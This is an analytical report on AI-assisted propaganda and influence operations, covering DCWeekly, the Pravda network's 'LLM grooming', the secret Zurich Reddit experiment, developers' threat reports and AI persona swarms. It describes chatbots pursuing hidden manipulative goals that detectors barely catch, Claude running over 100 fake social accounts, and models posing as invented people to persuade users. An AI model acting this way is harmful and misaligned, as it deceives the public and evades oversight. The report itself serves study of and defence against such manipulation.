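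Covertness is harder to measure. Participants in Akbulut and colleagues' policy studies rated Gemini 3.7 out of 5 for being balanced and objective when it had a hidden goal, and 3.5 when it was also using cues on request, so many of them can't have noticed how one-sided it was. When Jiang and colleagues told the chatbots to hide their goal, detectors trained on chatbots that pursued their goals openly could still recognise exploitation. But they could barely tell whether an operator had set a goal, scoring 53 to 61 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A regulator reading the airline's chat logs might therefore see that the chatbot had used a customer's money worries against her, but still be unable to show that the airline had told it to sell vouchers.

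## Documented campaigns and their effects

Investigators can sometimes read the prompts used in real influence operations, because careless operators publish them by accident. But investigators can rarely tell whether the output changed readers' minds, so most of the evidence is about what operators produced and how far it spread.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

DCWeekly.org looked like an American news site, with invented journalists and a steady supply of articles. In December 2023 the BBC, working with Clemson University, exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the site's archive to compare it before and after its operators adopted AI.

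Until September 2023 the operators copied articles from other outlets, mostly the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT, and sometimes replaced the source's name with their own. From 20 September the wording no longer matched the originals, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched. One article from that day contained a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

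Other leaked notes show what the operators wanted. According to one, the article took a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO. According to another, the article showed Democrats "in a negative light". The operators also had a model score possible stories. It gave a score of 75 to a Fox News report on alleged abuses at the US tax agency, partly because the story could affect public trust in government.

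The researchers analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in the busier part of the earlier period. They compared against the busier part because the operators had slowed down in the two months before the switch, and including those months would have made the increase look larger. They can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time.

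To find out whether the site also covered more subjects, they estimated how each article divided its attention among 28 topics and calculated the entropy of that division:

$$H(P) = -\sum_{i=1}^{28} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the article that belongs to topic $i$. An article about a single topic scores 0, and the score rises as the article is split more evenly among topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, so individual articles became more mixed on average. Wack and colleagues take this as a sign of a broader site, but a site that covered all 28 topics, one per article, would still score 0. The change of sources is better evidence that the site broadened. Once a model could translate articles and add the slant, the operators could use Russian articles and mainstream ones that didn't already have the slant.

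The researchers also showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten the site published before the switch and ten it published after. Articles from both periods increased agreement with their main claim. The earlier, copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance, and people found the site about equally credible in both periods. AI therefore let the operators publish more articles without measurably changing how persuasive they were. The survey used recruited participants, so it doesn't show how the site affected people who came across it on their own.

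The site's best-known success was a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. The AI-written articles were slanted versions of real news, and they probably served mainly to make the site look genuine enough for invented stories like this one to be believed.

Operators were still leaking their instructions three years later. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examines a network of 84 websites and finds at least one leak on 50 of them. One leaked checklist includes the item "Talk About Putin Positively", followed by the flattering phrases the model had added.

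### Whether the Pravda network changes what chatbots say

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, publishes far more than its few human visitors could read. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the network spans 150 domains and about 3.6 million articles. Some researchers suspect that the articles are meant for language models. They use the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with false claims so that models learn them in training or find them when they search.

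In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%, according to The Decoder.

Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reported a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* the same spring. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times from each of Manchester and Bern, and got 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, 14 of them from Gemini. The chatbots linked to Pravda sites in 34 answers (8%), nearly all from Copilot. Four of those answers used the link to support a false claim. About a third of the other 30 presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one explicitly called the site a source of disinformation.

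Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure ones meant to get past safety filters, and for mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it. Their own explanation is that when reputable outlets have published little on a subject, a gap researchers call a data void, a chatbot that searches the web will use whatever it finds, whether or not anyone set out to groom it. All 34 links came in reply to very specific questions on such subjects, for example alleged biological laboratories in Armenia.

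The two explanations are closer than the dispute suggests, because filling an empty subject with falsehoods exploits a data void. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes data voids as a possible target of hostile states. Alyukov and colleagues expected successful grooming to show up across all kinds of questions, but an operator would do best to start with subjects where there is no competition. Their audit is more convincing on how often this happens. A user has to ask a narrow question about a neglected subject, and the chatbot's safeguards then have to fail. But thirteen questions asked on a single day can't establish the rate for today's models, and neither test measured whether users believed the answers.

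There is better evidence that governments influence models through ordinary state media. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced state-coordinated text into open training data, tested its effects in pre-training experiments, and audited commercial models. They found that models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This cross-country comparison shows only a correlation, which is why they needed the experiments. A state newspaper's propaganda may reach a foreign chatbot's users without anyone planning it.

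### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members. Users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they award it a "delta". This gives the forum a public record of which comments persuaded people, which influence operations lack.

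The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments of three kinds. Some came from a general prompt. Others were personalised using a second model's guesses about the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their past posts. The rest came from a model fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas. According to a draft of the results, the general comments won deltas 17% of the time, the personalised ones 18% and those from the fine-tuned model 9%, compared with about 3% for human users.

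The apparently enormous gap between AI and people may be misleading because the researchers didn't randomly assign posters to hear from one or the other. They chose which posts to answer and wrote full replies, while the human comments included anything people wrote. The comparison among the AI comments is more reliable, and it showed that the guessed profiles made almost no difference.

Some accounts claimed to be people they weren't, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers had also falsely told the models that the users had consented. After the forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, the university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

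An invented life story misleads readers differently from an invented statistic, because people on that forum often defer to someone who has lived through the thing under discussion, and they can't check a stranger's past. It is reasonable for readers to give such testimony extra weight, but the researchers had faked it. The posters had asked only for other people to challenge their views.

### What the developers' reports contain

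Companies that run chatbots have a unique view of influence campaigns because they can read the campaign operators' prompts. OpenAI began reporting on influence operations in 2024. Its *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) found no significant increase in any operation's audience due to the company's services. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said at the time that AI could produce content but couldn't put it "in front of people in a way that seems credible", LAist reported.

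The operations that OpenAI has exposed since then mostly fit this description, but two reached further. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes both, one run from Russia and the other from Iran. Each hid behind organisations or people that looked independent.

The Russian operators tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet reported one such event, a Polish outlet picked it up, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on Bandera's supporters in response.

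The operators also ran a research centre that employed people in Latin America. These employees apparently did not know who they were working for, and Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published seems to have been their own research. The operators used ChatGPT to write some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, but they mainly used it to write reports to their superiors.

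The Iranian operators relied on the model more. They invented seven authors and used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the war between the US and Iran and to write the emails pitching the articles to editors. Almost 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, one of the researchers behind the DCWeekly study, is quoted by NPR and thinks an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write publishable English a few years ago.

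OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a third case, the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel whose website listed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found 34 of them elsewhere on the internet. One, about migration, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. The institute also published a "sovereignty index" favorable to Russia. The campaign used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the institute and its material.

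OpenAI rates such operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for content that stays in one small community, to 6, for content that provokes a change of policy or a risk of violence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) gives the ratings for the two October cases:

| Operation | Main use of the model | How far it reached | Rating |
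|---|---|---|---|
| Russian front in Latin America | Internal reports | Press in two countries, one politician's response | 5 |
| Iranian articles | Polishing articles and emails to editors | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
| Iranian comments | Batches of social media comments | Few views, likes or replies | 2 |
| Burke Institute | Promotional posts | Few views, but Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers each | Low 3 |

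The rating measures how far a story spread, not how much AI helped it spread or how many people believed it. The highest-rated operation used the model mostly for paperwork. Much of what is known about that operation comes from its own internal reports, in which the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI warns against taking these claims at face value.

Other operations seem to have had little effect. In June 2026 OpenAI reported on a campaign, probably run from China, against American data centres. The operators wrote their prompts in Chinese and posed as Americans from varied backgrounds, according to OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026). OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) adds that they asked ChatGPT for code to automate logging in to several platforms. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* said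 in its headline that the campaign "achieved basically nothing".

Models sometimes refuse to help with influence campaigns. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT declined to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but edited status reports on other covert operations for the same person. Operators can also try another model after a refusal.

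In 2025, Anthropic described a more automated operation, in which a commercial service had used Claude to run more than 100 social media accounts for several clients with different political aims. Claude wrote comments and decided when each account should comment, like, share or ignore a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral. Google reported in January 2025 that propagandists had used its Gemini models for research, translation and drafting, and that Iranian groups were responsible for about three-quarters of that use.

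These reports can't show how common successful operations are. Each company can describe only the operators it catches on its own models, and people who run a model on their own computers don't appear. The failed operations they describe may also matter less than the number of people who can now afford to try. A head of investigations at Alethea, a firm that detects disinformation, told Axios that AI has lowered the cost of entry enough for many more companies to sell influence services (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025).

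### Personas that imitate public agreement

Anthropic's case resembles an early version of what Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues expect next. Their 2026 *Science* paper, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describes groups of AI agents that each keep a lasting identity and memory, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt to how people respond, and need little human supervision. Older bot networks were easy to spot because they posted the same text repeatedly. A swarm could join a local forum and chat about football for a month before posting concerns about the water.

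The danger they stress most is false consensus. People reasonably treat agreement among strangers as evidence, but only if the strangers reached their views independently. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 1% chance that her water is unsafe, and that a neighbour is twice as likely to complain if it is unsafe as if it is fine. (The numbers are invented.) After ten independent complaints, her odds should be

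$$\frac{1}{99} \times 2^{10} = \frac{1024}{99}$$

which is a probability of about 91%. If the filter seller runs all ten accounts and would have complained whatever the state of the water, the complaints tell her nothing and she should stay at 1%.

Ten posts from fake accounts can mislead a reader even if none of them contains a false statement. One can ask when the council last tested the water, another can link to a genuine article about lead, and a third can say that people deserve answers. Together they give the false impression that ten people are worried. Accounts that claim to be local parents do make a false statement, and a profile with an invented name may make one too. But on a forum where everyone uses a nickname, a fact-checker going through the posts would find nothing to correct. The evidence is in the accounts' timing and connections, which only the platform can see properly.

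*The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* compares a real tactic, in which many accounts post the same message, with a version in which ChatGPT rewords the message for each account. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, the reworded posts strengthened the impression that other people believed a false story, compared with no such posts, while the identical posts didn't. Direct comparisons of the two kinds mostly found no clear difference, so the advantage of rewording is uncertain. The researchers also showed participants the posts, whereas a real campaign would first have to get people to see them.

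### The dispute over impact

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They wrote that more false content wouldn't matter much, because there was already far more than anyone could read and demand limits its spread. Most people see little of it and prefer news sources they trust, while the few who look for it can find plenty. More polished falsehoods wouldn't make much difference either, since crude ones already satisfied that audience. They considered the evidence for personalised messages weak, and pointed out that a tailored message still has to reach its target.

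Since then the laboratory evidence has become much stronger. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that models can change minds, but considers persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting people's attention the hard part. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. That cost makes the saving far smaller than the price of generating text would suggest.

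Russia's operation during the 2016 US election shows that reach can be a poor measure of effect. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that, at its height, the operation had 400 staff and produced almost 1,000 items a week, and that it reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users. But Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) studied its Twitter accounts and found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and that exposure had no measurable relationship with people's attitudes or votes. Heavily exposed users were mostly strong Republicans, whose views had little room to shift further.

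**An illustration.** A rough estimate of how far a chatbot campaign would move average opinion in a country is

$$\Delta = E \times r \times p$$

where $E$ is the effect of one conversation in the laboratory, $r$ is the share of the population that has the conversation, and $p$ is the share of the effect that is left when it matters. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on British policy, the effect was 12.9 points on a 100-point scale and 1.9 points five to ten months later, so $p$ is about 0.15. The values for reach are invented:

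| Scenario | $E$ | $r$ | $p$ | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unknown chatbot, months before a vote | 12.9 | 1% | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| An unknown chatbot, the day before | 12.9 | 1% | 1 | 0.13 |
| A popular assistant, months before | 12.9 | 30% | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| A popular assistant, the day before | 12.9 | 30% | 1 | 3.9 |

The estimates in every row of the table are probably too high. The researchers paid people to have these conversations, and nobody argued the other side, whereas in a real campaign an opponent would have chatbots too. A shift in agreement is also not the same as a change in votes. The estimates vary about 200-fold across the table, even though the model is equally persuasive in every row.

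The first row supports the sceptics, and it fits nearly every operation that developers have exposed. It also supports one of the replies to them, that such effects could exist undetected. If opinions vary with a standard deviation of 30 points, a survey comparing two similar countries, one with the campaign and one without, would need about 35 million people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.02 points. The absence of a measured effect is therefore weak evidence that there was none, but good evidence that there wasn't a large one. A change of 0.02 points could decide only an extremely close vote.

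Another reply is that current models have new capabilities. DCWeekly ran on a model from the GPT-3 family, and the 2016 operation used no language model. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to a current model, compared with 24–34% of those who had talked to a human persuader. Studies of old campaigns can't show what such a model would do in a new one, but they do show how hard it was to find an audience, which better arguments don't make easier.

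The last two rows pose the most serious problem for the sceptical view. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics. Anyone who can influence those chatbots doesn't have to compete for attention, because users come with their own questions. A developer could influence them deliberately through training or a system prompt, and Waight and colleagues' results suggest that governments that control their media already influence them to some extent. Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument applies best to outsiders who have to push their content at people, and much less to a source that people already use and trust.

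*Generative AI, propaganda, and digital authoritarianism* (Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley, 2026) compares six countries, including Hungary, India and Nigeria. It finds that the ways political elites use generative AI for propaganda, and the extent to which they use it, differ from country to country. It also criticises research that assumes the technology has a transformative effect on propaganda.

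### Which cases are manipulation

The best-documented cases differ a good deal in whether they meet the definitions:

| Case | What the audience didn't know | Manipulation? |
|---|---|---|
| DCWeekly's rewritten news | Who ran the site, and that the slant was ordered | Yes, as part of the site |
| Pravda claims in chatbot answers | Where the claim came from | By the network, if it meant to reach chatbots' users |
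| Zurich comments with invented lives | That a program wrote them and the stories were false | Yes |
| Iranian articles | That the authors didn't exist | Probably |
| Burke Institute | That its experts hadn't written for it | Yes, where anyone relied on it |
| Posts against data centres | That the Americans were invented | Attempted, with little sign of success |
| Internal reports, translation, login code | Not aimed at the public | No |

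The invented life stories on Reddit are the clearest case of manipulation. The researchers hid their influence and used it to exploit people's trust in personal experience, which meets Susser and colleagues' criteria, and they misrepresented the evidence, which meets El-Sayed and colleagues' criteria. The comments that made only general arguments are less clear, because readers could inspect and reject the arguments even though they didn't know a program had written them.

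A rewritten article on DCWeekly might have been fair comment in a magazine known to be partisan. It was part of a manipulation because it helped readers mistake a Russian operation for an American newspaper. The Burke Institute used genuine scholarship in the same way, and most of that scholarship may well have been true. A detector that looks for false claims or frightening language would have found little wrong with either.

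The Iranian articles are harder to classify because a false name doesn't make an argument bad. A reader convinced by the reasoning has lost little by not knowing who wrote it, but a reader who trusted the article because its author was supposedly an independent journalist has been misled about a fact that affects how much to trust it.

When a chatbot repeats a claim from the Pravda network, this is usually just an error, much like a hallucination. If the network planted the claim so that chatbots would repeat it, the network is manipulating the user through a model that isn't part of the plan.

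The posts that nobody read count as manipulation only under theories such as Klenk's, which depend on what the manipulator tried to do. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* describes several operations that mass-produced provocative content and got minimal engagement. AI mainly lowered the cost of these failed operations. The paperwork isn't manipulation of the public under any theory, although the Russian operators' reports contained false claims that misled their own superiors.
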